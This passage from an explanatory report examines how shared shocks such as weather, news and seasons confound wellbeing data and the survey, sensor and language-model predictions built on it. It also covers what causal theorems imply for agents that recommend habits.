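Each day's reports are worth at most 1/ρ = 100 independent ones. If the study collected the same 30,000 reports over 300 days, at 100 a day, they would be worth about 15,000 independent ones.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the calculation treats the days as independent, and rainy days and big news stories tend to come in runs. A study of 30 days also has only 30 values of any day-level variable, so one unusual day can change the result.

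The correction matters less when answers from the same day are only weakly correlated. Sunshine explains about 0.006% of the variation in Australians' life satisfaction. If sunshine were the only thing linking answers from the same day, the design effect with 1,000 reports a day would be 1.06. The correction also doesn't apply to comparisons within each day, such as between people who walked that day and people who didn't.

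### The cloud-cover test

In 2001, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that passing influences could distort both the outcome in a survey analysis and the factors used to explain it. Someone in a good mood might rate both their life and their health more highly, which would link the two answers even if health had no effect on life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh used cloud cover to test whether this happens.

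The data came from two Canadian telephone surveys conducted between 2002 and 2005. Barrington-Leigh matched respondents to nearby weather stations and calculated the average cloud cover over the week before each interview. Each station had a separate baseline for each calendar month. Barrington-Leigh then estimated how life satisfaction was related to health, trust in neighbours and income, with and without controls for the weather.

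Controlling for the weather barely changed the results. Among the same 4,955 people, the coefficient for health went from 2.42 to 2.43, for trust from 0.59 to 0.61, and for income from 0.44 to 0.43. These changes are much smaller than the standard errors, which were between 0.11 and 0.15.

Trust was the most likely of the three to show a distortion. In some analyses, people trusted their neighbours less and were less satisfied with their lives after a cloudy week. Cloud had no clear effect on how people rated their health, and its effect on trust was apparently too small to matter compared with the lasting differences between people.

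Controlling for recent cloud is a weaker test for distorted answers than it appears. The larger study by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad suggests that recent cloud has little effect on life satisfaction. If so, controlling for it will change the results little, whether or not stronger influences distort the answers.

One coefficient in that larger study, for having been absent from work the previous week, did change when the analysis included weather. In the survey that followed the same people, it went from −0.03 without weather controls to −0.21 with them. But the analysis without weather controls used 14,073 answers and the one with them used 9,841, so the difference may come from who was left in the sample. An analysis of 10,488 answers that controlled only for rain also gave −0.21.

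These results are reassuring about the links between life satisfaction and fairly stable things such as health, trust and income. They are much weaker evidence about momentary mood, or about habits such as walking that change with the day's weather. They also don't rule out distortion by the news, or by the seasons, whose effects the monthly baselines had already removed. A strong enough influence can shift several answers in the same interview, as the political questions in Gallup's poll did.

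## What do models trained on wellbeing data pick up?

A model trained on surveys mostly learns which people tend to be satisfied with their lives. Health, income and marriage change slowly, so the weather or the news on the day of the interview adds little to the model's predictions. Models that use data from phones and wearables are usually trained to predict daily changes in mood, so shared shocks could account for more of what they learn. Large language models can predict wellbeing from what they learned from text, without training on survey answers.

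### Survey answers

*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* covers more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States between 2010 and 2018. The researchers compared ordinary regression with methods that combine many decision trees. The best of these, gradient boosting, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of respondents and tested it on the other 20%.

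They began with a short list of standard variables, including age, health, income, marital status and the month of the interview. They then used nearly every variable in a single wave of each survey, except mental health and direct questions about wellbeing. This came to 67 variables in the American survey and about 450 in each of the others. The table gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each model explained (R²).

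| Survey | Standard variables, regression | Standard variables, gradient boosting | All variables, regression | All variables, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.318 |
| Britain | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.215 | 0.243 |
| United States | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.270 | 0.280 |

Extra variables helped far more than the better algorithm, which never added more than 0.034. Even the best model explained less than a third of the variation. No model could explain all of it, because people's answers to the life satisfaction question correlate at only about 0.59 when they are asked twice. The researchers treat that figure as the upper limit for any model. Strictly, it limits only how well a model can predict the stable part of people's answers, which doesn't include the effect of a shock that shifts everyone's answers on one day. A model that knew the date could in theory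 do slightly better, but the Australian results on sunshine suggest the gain for life satisfaction would be tiny.

The appendix to the working-paper version of *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* lists the ten most important predictors in each country. For gradient boosting, the top two in Germany were whether poor health limits a person's social life and how much they worry. In Britain they were worrying and feeling relaxed. In the United States they were learning something every day and thinking highly of one's city, followed by income. The month of the interview was not in the top ten anywhere. The American data also include the day of the week. Tuesday and Wednesday appear near the bottom of two top-ten lists for feelings on the previous day, but their importance rounds to zero.

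The calendar therefore adds very little to these models directly, but shared shocks can also affect them through people's other answers. One of the five most important predictors in the American data is how people rate the national economy, which most people learn about from the news. A bad week for the economy could lower both that rating and the ladder score. A passing mood could also affect whether people say they learn something every day or that their city is perfect.

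### What shuffling a variable measures

To rank the variables, the researchers shuffled one column of the test data at a time, so that each person received someone else's income, for example, and recorded how far R² fell. They repeated this ten times and averaged the drops. This average, called permutation importance, measures how much the model relies on a variable, not how people's wellbeing would change if the variable did.

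The drop in R² from shuffling a variable is also not a share of the variation that the model explains. In the American data, shuffling an index of physical health lowered R² for negative feelings by 0.50, although the full model's R² was only 0.46. This is possible because predictions based on the wrong person's health can be worse than guessing the average. The measure of negative feelings also included physical pain, which favored health as a predictor.

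The earlier example of walking and mood shows how a shared shock inflates importance. Walking has a true effect of 0.1, but a model without weather data predicts mood as 0.4 times walking. In general, if a model with one input predicts βX, its mean squared error is Var(Y) − β²Var(X). If each person gets a stranger's value of X, the error becomes Var(Y) + β²Var(X). So

increase in error = 2β²Var(X)

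When the coefficient on walking is β = 0.4 and Var(X) = 1, shuffling walking increases the error by 0.32. In a model that also includes the weather, the coefficient is 0.1, and the same shuffle increases the error by 0.02. Walking looks 16 times as important in the first model, although its effect on mood is the same in both.

A variable that really affects wellbeing can also look unimportant. Shuffling income will barely reduce the model's accuracy if the model can use rent and savings instead. A variable that hardly differs between respondents will have low importance however strongly it affects them, so clean drinking water would probably rank near the bottom in all three of these countries.

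### Phones and wearables

A model that predicts mood from phone data can have high reported accuracy without having learned anything about changes in mood. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, compared such models with simply guessing that each person feels the way they usually do. Mood varies much more between people than within one person over time, so this guess can explain more than 80% of the variation in some mood measures, but it can't detect when someone has got worse. In a review of studies that predicted mood or stress from sensor data, about 77% did not report how accurate this guess would have been.

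DeMasi and colleagues also built their own models to predict stress and happiness from phone location data. They used two public datasets, taking 15 students from StudentLife and 31 people at another American university from Friends and Family.

| Data and task | Error when guessing each person's usual state | Error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.5% | 18.7% |
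| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| StudentLife, level of stress | 0.75 points | 0.78 points |
| Friends and Family, level of happiness | 0.81 points | 0.83 points |
| Friends and Family, level of stress | 1.10 points | 1.13 points |

The models did worse than the rule in four of the six tasks and were not significantly better in any, though the samples were too small to rule out a slight improvement. But the same models looked impressive against the baseline most studies used, which was guessing the same state for everyone.

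A second weakness appears when researchers test a model on data from another year. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested 18 algorithms on phone and wristband data from 497 American students, collected over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Each algorithm used four weeks of data to detect whether a student had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for students with and without symptoms, so guessing scores 0.5.

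When the algorithms were trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the rest, the best one scored 0.69. When they were trained on three years and tested on the fourth, the same algorithm scored 0.50, and none did better than 0.55. The best score was only 0.57 when they were tested on the same students in a different year, so the drop can't come only from predicting students who weren't in the training data. The pandemic probably accounts for some of the drop, since daily steps fell by nearly half between the first two years and the last two.

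The score of 0.69 may be too high. Students answered weekly, and each prediction used the previous 28 days of behaviour. The last report in a student's training data and the first in their test data could therefore share three weeks of behaviour.

Newer studies have not solved the problem. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 reports from students at a Korean university in three yearly waves, along with data from their phones and wristbands. The models predicted whether a report was high or low on four scales, including stress and how pleasant the student felt. They were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high report above a randomly chosen low one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

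Averaged over the four scales, the best models scored 0.598 on later reports from the same people, 0.568 on new people in the same wave and 0.542 on a different year. The score for stress fell the most, from 0.627 to 0.525. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever model did best on each scale. The waves also differed in their participants, devices and questionnaires, so Zhang, Park and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the passage of time.

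Models can also fail across groups. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students, and another in which the relationship between phone use and anxiety changed from year to year.

Some associations hold from year to year. In all four years of the GLOBEM data, students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night reported more symptoms. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) also reports that lower mobility and irregular sleep were signs of depression across several yearly groups in the same data. But even the strongest correlations that Xu and colleagues highlight are only slightly above 0.1, so each explains just over 1% of the variation and is of little use for judging whether a particular student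 is depressed.

### How the date gets into the data

After dates are removed from a dataset, the remaining data still carry information about them. On a day of heavy snow, most people in a city take fewer steps, get less daylight and stay at home. They go to bed late on the first night of a holiday. A person who writes about the fire at Notre-Dame is probably writing in the middle of April 2019. Steps, light, sleep, location and words can all help identify a day or a season, even if nobody recorded the snow or the fire.

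Xu and colleagues trained a small model to identify which of the four years a day of someone's behaviour came from. The model was right 62% of the time after training on a single student's data and 91% of the time after training on data from a hundred students. Always guessing the year with the most students would be right about 31% of the time. Rescaling each student's data to their own usual range reduced the differences between years but did not remove them.

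Researchers usually test their models on a random sample of the reports, which can hide confounding by shared shocks. Suppose a hundred people report their mood every day for two months, and the researchers set aside a random fifth of the reports for testing. For every test report, the training data contain about 80 reports from the same day. If it snowed on the day of some terrible news, the model may learn to associate few steps and little light with low mood. It will then do well on the test reports from that day, even if the news alone caused the low mood. The following winter, it will predict low mood on every snowy day and often be wrong.

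Holding out whole people rather than individual reports does not prevent this, because the people in the test group lived through the same days as the people in the training data. The EmoPhone study's score of 0.568 comes from such a test. The team removed participant numbers and times from the inputs but kept steps and sleep. Testing on days absent from the training data would expose the error.

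A small shared effect can produce scores like these. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for 80% of the variation in mood, and day-to-day changes shared by everyone account for 1%. The shared changes then account for 5% of the variation within each person. If a model identifies every day perfectly but uses no other information, its predictions will have a correlation of √0.05 = 0.22 with each person's changes in mood. If moods follow a bell curve and the researchers split each person's reports at the midpoint, the model will have an AUROC of about 0.60. If the shared changes account for only 1% of the variation within each person, the AUROC will be about 0.55.

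An equally strong real link between sleep and mood would give the same score, so this does not prove that the EmoPhone models recognise days. But when scores are this close to chance, researchers can't ignore shared shocks just because they explain only a few per cent of the variation.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) shows how easily day-level information enters a model. It predicts which social media sessions people will regret, rather than their mood, and tests its models on shuffled data from the same people. With phone data alone, the models averaged an AUROC of 0.73. The four most important inputs were screen time on the previous and current days, the day of the study and the hour. The study suggests that regret depends on daily habits, but these inputs may instead help to identify the day. The previous day's screen time is the same for every session in a day, so a model trained on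 some of those sessions may identify the others and predict the same answer for them.

Weekly patterns cause similar difficulties. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used phones to measure how much people smiled. The average for each day of the week correlated at 0.92 with national survey data on happiness. This is weaker evidence that smiles track happiness than it sounds, because a week has only seven days and almost anything people do more at weekends would follow a similar pattern. People also smiled more on days when they were more active and got more light, so fine weather could explain part of both results.

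### A model that uses the weather

In *Daily Stress Recognition from Mobile Phone Data, Weather Conditions and Individual Traits*, Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues (2014) used weather data directly as an input to a model of stress. For about six months from November 2010, 111 people in an American student residence rated their stress every evening. The final model used 32 inputs, including personality scores, phone records and that day's temperature, humidity, visibility and wind speed. When inputs were ranked by how much accuracy fell without them, temperature came sixth and humidity eighth, behind the five personality traits. The four weather readings came first when inputs were ranked by how well they helped the decision trees separate stressed days from the rest.

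Everyone lived in the same place, so they all had the same weather readings on a given day. Four such readings together nearly identify the date. The team split the data into training and test sets by person but not by day, so the same day could appear in both. The model could have learned that people were stressed on a particular cold, windy day, perhaps because of an exam, and then predicted stress for other residents on that day.

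The team also tested the model with some inputs removed. It was right 72% of the time with all inputs, 46% without weather data, and 36% with only weather data, when it labelled every day as stressed. Both smaller models did worse than labelling every day "not stressed", which would have been right 64% of the time. A sound model with useless inputs should do about as well as that fixed guess. Something was probably wrong with how the smaller models assigned the two labels, so the comparison can't show how much the weather contributed.

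None of the studies here measures how much of a model's accuracy comes from shared shocks, or trains a model of depression in one season and tests it in another. The GLOBEM team collected data only in spring to keep the season constant, so the drop in accuracy between years doesn't show how the models would do in winter. As an easy first check, based on DeMasi and colleagues' simple rule, researchers could report how well they would have done by guessing each day's average mood, just as they should report how well they would have done by guessing each person's average.

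### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented case of a model that learned the season, though it comes from outside wellbeing research. Starting in 2008, it used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani (2014) examined its failures in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on doctor visits and kept the terms that matched best. With so many terms and so few data points, some were bound to match by chance or because they followed the same season. The engineers removed some obvious examples by hand, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. Lazer and colleagues conclude that the first version of Google Flu Trends was partly detecting flu and partly detecting winter.

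In most years, a system that detects flu is hard to tell apart from one that detects winter, because flu comes in winter. In 2009, a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed it. Google then revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search service contributed to this by altering what people searched for. They also found that official figures three weeks out of date predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did.

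A model of mood can easily have the same problem. Bogomolov and colleagues started with about 500 possible inputs and had roughly 190 days of data, covering only one winter. Flu researchers could at least discover the error using official counts of doctor visits. If a wellbeing model predicts too much sadness in January, nobody will notice unless someone also asks people how they feel.

### Language models

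A language model can estimate a person's life satisfaction from a written description of them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with international survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries, using four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. The models did worst for people who were dissatisfied with their lives.

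Regression had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from other people's answers to the same survey. All four language models are also old as of late 2026, so newer ones may make smaller errors. The kinds of errors are more informative than their size. The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four predicted that education strongly raises life satisfaction, but in the survey it made little difference once the researchers controlled for income and other circumstances. One would expect errors like these from a model that learned what people write about happiness.

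The language models also missed most of the differences between countries. After allowing for people's circumstances, average life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though the descriptions named the country. A recession or a war that lowers a whole nation's answers would contribute to these differences. Models like these may therefore miss a large shared shock altogether, while a model trained on daily reports may attribute its effect to a habit.

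Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models rely on similarity between words, and tested this in a preregistered experiment. They gave the models made-up research papers about imaginary causes of life satisfaction. One pair of causes was hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and the papers linked one to higher satisfaction and the other to lower. The researchers then wrote five descriptions that moved gradually in meaning from one cause to the other, and asked the models to predict the satisfaction of people who fitted each one. They did this for four pairs of causes, with 400 prompts for each description.

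Predictions from GPT, Gemma and LLaMA shifted gradually along the scale, although the papers covered only its two ends. The pattern reversed when the researchers swapped which end was good. Unrelated made-up papers had no such effect. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but the shift was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models treat similar wording as if it meant similar causes.

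The experiment shows that the models extend a claim to things that sound similar, but it doesn't show that this is always a mistake. A person who knew only what the papers said might also guess that something halfway between the two causes has an effect halfway between theirs. The risk is greater with real topics, where phrases with similar meanings can describe things with quite different effects. For example, "sunny days" and "time outdoors" often appear together in cheerful writing, but a person can choose only the second.

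The newest systems apply language models to sensor data. In OAK-Mind, separate copies of one language model, GPT-5.4, examine changes in a student's sleep, activity, movements and phone use. Another copy combines their reports, and a final one estimates whether the student's symptoms have improved, worsened or stayed the same since an earlier questionnaire. For depression in the GLOBEM data, the system was right 56% of the time, compared with 47% for the best conventionally trained model and 45% for always answering "the same". The test included only 124 students, so the margin of error on the 56% is about 9 percentage points. In a second dataset with 40 students, the system scored 52%, against 48% for the best trained model.

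Ji and colleagues gave the system no examples from other students, so it couldn't learn from them that a particular week had been bad for everyone. But the season could still affect its estimates. The team told the system that more consistent movement and more outings can be signs that depression is easing. The GLOBEM data come only from ten-week spring terms, and each student's two questionnaires had to be at least 50 days apart. For students who took part in a single year, the second therefore came when the days were longer and usually warmer. If the whole class went out more because the weather had improved, the system could rate many of them as less depressed. It had no calendar dates it could use to adjust for the season.

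## Can a model that predicts wellbeing say what would change it?

Even if developers overcame these problems and built a model that accurately predicted the mood of new people on new days, its predictions might not show users which habits to change. Different causal explanations can fit the same records equally well and lead to different advice.

### Two explanations for the same records

In an invented example, an app asks 1,000 people, each on a different day, where they ate lunch and what mood they are in.

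| | Good mood | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
| Ate outside | 350 | 150 |
| Ate inside | 200 | 300 |

Of the people who ate outside, 70% were in a good mood, compared with 40% of those who ate inside.

Perhaps eating outside lifts people's mood, and nothing else links the two. If an employer then got everyone to eat outside, the share in a good mood would rise from 55% to 70%.

Or perhaps sunshine affects both where people eat and their mood, and eating outside has no effect on mood. Suppose half of the days are sunny. On sunny days, 80% of people eat outside and 80% are in a good mood. On dull days, 20% eat outside and 30% are in a good mood. Four fifths of outdoor lunches and one fifth of indoor lunches are then on sunny days, so the share in a good mood is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% for outdoor eaters and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% for indoor eaters. These are the same figures as before,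 but if everyone ate outside, the overall share in a good mood would stay at 55%.

As in the earlier example of walking, more records wouldn't help anyone choose between the two explanations, because both predict the same shares. A third explanation, that a good mood leads people to eat outside, also predicts those shares.

The records do rule out some effects. Nobody knows how the 500 people who ate inside would have felt outside. If all of them would have been in a low mood, sending everyone outside would produce 350 good moods. If all of them would have been in a good mood, it would produce 850. By the same reasoning, keeping everyone inside would produce between 200 and 700. The effect of eating outside instead of inside therefore lies between 350 − 700 = −350 and 850 − 200 = +650 good moods per 1,000 people. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the range would still be 1,000 good moods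 wide and include zero.

Narrowing it takes an assumption or other data, such as a record of each day's sunshine.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that confounding also affects AI systems that learn from records of other people's decisions. For example, a human coach might suggest walks mostly on fine days, and the good weather would make the suggestions look more effective than they are.

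### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one.

The lunch example illustrates the idea behind the proof. A forecaster guesses whether someone is in a good or a low mood, and scores one point for a correct guess. An experimenter makes the person eat outside with probability q, and otherwise does something certain to put them in a low mood. The forecaster knows q but can't see the person.

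If eating outside lifts mood, the chance of a good mood is 0.7q, so the best guess switches from "low" to "good" when q passes 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If sunshine explains the records, the chance is 0.55q and the best guess switches when q passes 0.91. Anyone who sees where a perfect forecaster switches can therefore work out how eating outside affects mood. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal diagram and its probabilities. If the forecaster is somewhat worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

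The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" change to every relevant variable, such as fixing it at one value or shifting it by a set amount, and under random mixtures of these changes.
- The relevant variables must include all common causes, though the agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision must not alter the environment in ways that affect its score. A mood forecast meets this condition, but an attempt to improve someone's mood does not.

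Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without the last condition. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope with unannounced changes can also cope with announced ones, so the theorem applies to it too. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

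None of this implies that a model trained on passive records has learned what causes what. Such a model can be very accurate while conditions stay the same, but the theorem applies only to agents that do well when conditions change. It therefore doesn't apply to the mood models that did little better than chance in a new year.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can acquire a causal model from whatever data it has. Richens and Everitt point out that this is impossible if the training data fit several causal models. In the lunch example with q = 0.8, the chance of a good mood is 56% if lunch affects mood and 44% if sunshine explains the records. A forecaster trained only on the app's records would make the same guess in both cases, so in one of them it would be right 44% of the time when it could have been right 56%.

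### Agents that pursue long-term goals

A later theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's choices contain a predictive model of the environment. The model gives the probability P of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at most a fraction δ below that of the best possible agent, then

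error in P ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a 50% chance and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 steps and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because their choices can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities. A system that aims only to raise a user's next mood rating might therefore succeed without a model of how the user's life works.

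The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and that the environment's rules never change. Unrecorded sunshine would violate the first assumption. Even a perfect model may not show whether one variable causes another when both change in the same step. An agent could know exactly how often outdoor lunches and good moods follow each message it sends, without knowing whether the lunches cause the good moods. It might then be unable to predict how moods would change if the employer closed the indoor canteen.

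Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But these agents had learned from records of randomly chosen actions, which are in effect experimental data. Records of people's own choices could be confounded.

### Simulated people in real experiments

Researchers can test a model's causal predictions directly by having it predict the results of an experiment already run on people. Several 2026 studies did this with language models playing the participants. They mostly measured beliefs and behaviour rather than mood, but they show whether a model that matches people's answers also predicts how those answers would change.

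Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention had people write a letter to future generations. Li and Ji gave language models a profile of each participant and the text of any intervention that person received. The models then predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that led to tree planting.

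On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, compared with 23.0 and 23.7 for two standard regression methods. But the language models' predictions of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4.

Part of every method's error comes from sampling noise in the experiment, which had only about 80 people per intervention in each country on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, even perfect predictions of the true effects would miss the measured ones by nearly 4 points. The regressions may therefore be close to the best possible accuracy, while the language models are well short of it.

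Li and Ji also chose prompts by how well the models' answers matched those of people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The prompt that did best on this test gave the model the answers of six similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason from a person's values to their actions made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine, but this test would not consistently have selected it.

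One possible reason for the errors is that the models link beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about values raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the best estimates of effects. All three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

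### When predicting no effect does just as well

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on part of an experiment helps it predict the experiment's effects. They used two trials that tried to increase Covid vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They trained four models on a fifth of each trial, which served as the pilot, and compared the models' predictions with results from another three fifths. The table shows the typical error in the estimated effects, in percentage points.

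| Prediction | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Language models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error that chance could plausibly produce | 3.5 | 14.3 |

Most of the vaccination rates the models predicted were within the range that chance would produce, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were no better than assuming that nothing worked. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points, while the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Training on related studies before the pilot reduced the error in Ghana to between 3.8 and 8.3 points, but the improvement could be due to chance. These trials were too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects.

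The Swedish results show how a model can miss a treatment effect almost entirely and still look accurate. The same models were fairly good at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, reducing the squared error by 15% to 17% compared with using each group's average. According to Batistoni and colleagues, a treatment effect of 5 points changes the average squared error by only about 0.002.

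In Ghana, the models learned something close to a shared shock. Vaccination rates varied widely between villages, and the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each intervention. By chance, a small cash payment looked more effective in the pilot than it was, with an effect of 22.4 points compared with 13.3 in the part of the trial that the team set aside for testing. The models reproduced the larger effect in the pilot villages, but they had linked the higher vaccination mainly to the villages' names rather than to the payment. In other villages, they predicted an effect of only 1.8 to 6.6 points.

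*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines a common test of whether a simulation agrees with an experiment. Researchers choose a margin, such as 0.10 standard deviations, and the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human effect lies within that margin. A rule that always predicts zero will pass whenever the human effect is small and precisely measured.

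In one of their experiments, some of the 4,003 American participants learned that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. Learning this changed their intention to speak publicly about the issue by 0.007 standard deviations (standard error 0.028). The zero rule passes because 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053, which is below 0.10. Two of the smaller language models also passed, even though they predicted an effect in the wrong direction. Across four such comparisons in two experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three and the zero rule passed all four.

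The message had a much larger effect on what people thought other Americans believed, shifting it by 0.351 standard deviations. Claude's simulated participants shifted by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. But all five models that answered these questions showed a smaller shift than people did.

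Claude did get one pattern right. People who had most underestimated support for climate action changed their beliefs more than others, and the simulated participants showed the same pattern almost as strongly.

### What language models gain from reading about experiments

The lunch records can't separate the two explanations, but a language model is trained on much more than records like these. Its training text includes reports of randomised experiments and textbook warnings about confounding, so it may have learned about the effects of interventions that other people carried out.

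The best evidence for this is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of ordinary people. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results.

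Shao and colleagues' analysis of the same data supports this conclusion. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed the agreement test on 16 comparisons where the zero rule failed. A simulation that ignored the interventions and had the same random noise would be expected to do so on about 1.6. GPT-4 still passed fewer comparisons overall than the zero rule, 58 of 156 compared with 72.

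Training on experiments may help further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the trained models matched people's answers better in new studies. Experiments are a better source of causal knowledge than passive records, but Li and Ji's results are a reason to check the predicted effects as well as the answers. Larger models may also be better. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *SimBench* that larger models generally came closer to the way groups of people answer questions, though *SimBench* did not test the effects of interventions.

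Language models are less reliable about the size of effects. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates in the 70 experiments were about twice as large as the real effects. This overestimation matters less when choosing which of two programmes to test than when deciding whether either is worth its cost.

The models can also predict effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. *The AI interviewer* cites a reproduction rate of 47% for interactions, where one thing changes the effect of another. A model that often misses interactions might not predict, for example, that a walking programme works better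 in summer than in winter.

Training on a published trial doesn't guarantee that a model will predict its results correctly either. OLMo 2, one of the models in Batistoni's study, had the Swedish vaccination trial in its training data but did not reproduce the trial's results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the American experiment on global warming every time Shao and colleagues asked about it, but still underestimated the change in beliefs.

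Describing an intervention in a prompt can also introduce confounding. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that such a description can change what kind of person a model simulates, even if the written profile stays the same. If a prompt mentions that someone ate lunch outside every day this month, the model may simulate a person who lives somewhere sunny or has a relaxed job. The result would reflect the kind of person who eats outside rather than the effect of making someone do so.

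A language model that saw the lunch records could still point out that sunshine might explain them. To work out how much of the 30-point gap sunshine explains, it would also need to know how much sunshine raises the chance of a good mood, and how much more likely outdoor lunches are than indoor ones to fall on a sunny day. In the example these are 50 and 60 points, so sunshine explains the whole gap. If sunshine raised the chance of a good mood by only 10 points, it would explain 6 of the 30.

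The model could use published research to estimate roughly how much sunshine affects mood. Most of that research suggests the effect is small, which would be a good reason to doubt that sunshine explains the whole gap. But the model can't learn from general reading how often these particular people eat outside in the sun, because that depends on where they live and work. It also can't learn there about a local event that the app didn't record, such as a rumour of redundancies that lowered everyone's mood and kept them at their desks.

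## What goes wrong if a capable agent acts on the learned associations?

An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions, such as sending reminders, rearranging a calendar or recommending a habit. Even if a language model can identify sunshine as a possible explanation for the benefit of eating lunch outside, an agent still has to decide whether to recommend eating there. If the agent's model of wellbeing treats a correlate as a cause, the harm depends partly on what the agent uses the model for.

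### The same error in three uses

Suppose an agent can get someone to do one extra unit of either walking or phoning a friend. Walking, from the earlier example, has a fitted slope of 0.4 because fine weather affects both walking and mood, but its true effect is 0.1. Phoning a friend has nothing to do with the weather, so its slope and its true effect are both 0.2. The agent picks walking and expects mood to rise by 0.4. Mood rises by 0.1, when the same effort spent on phoning would have raised it by 0.2.

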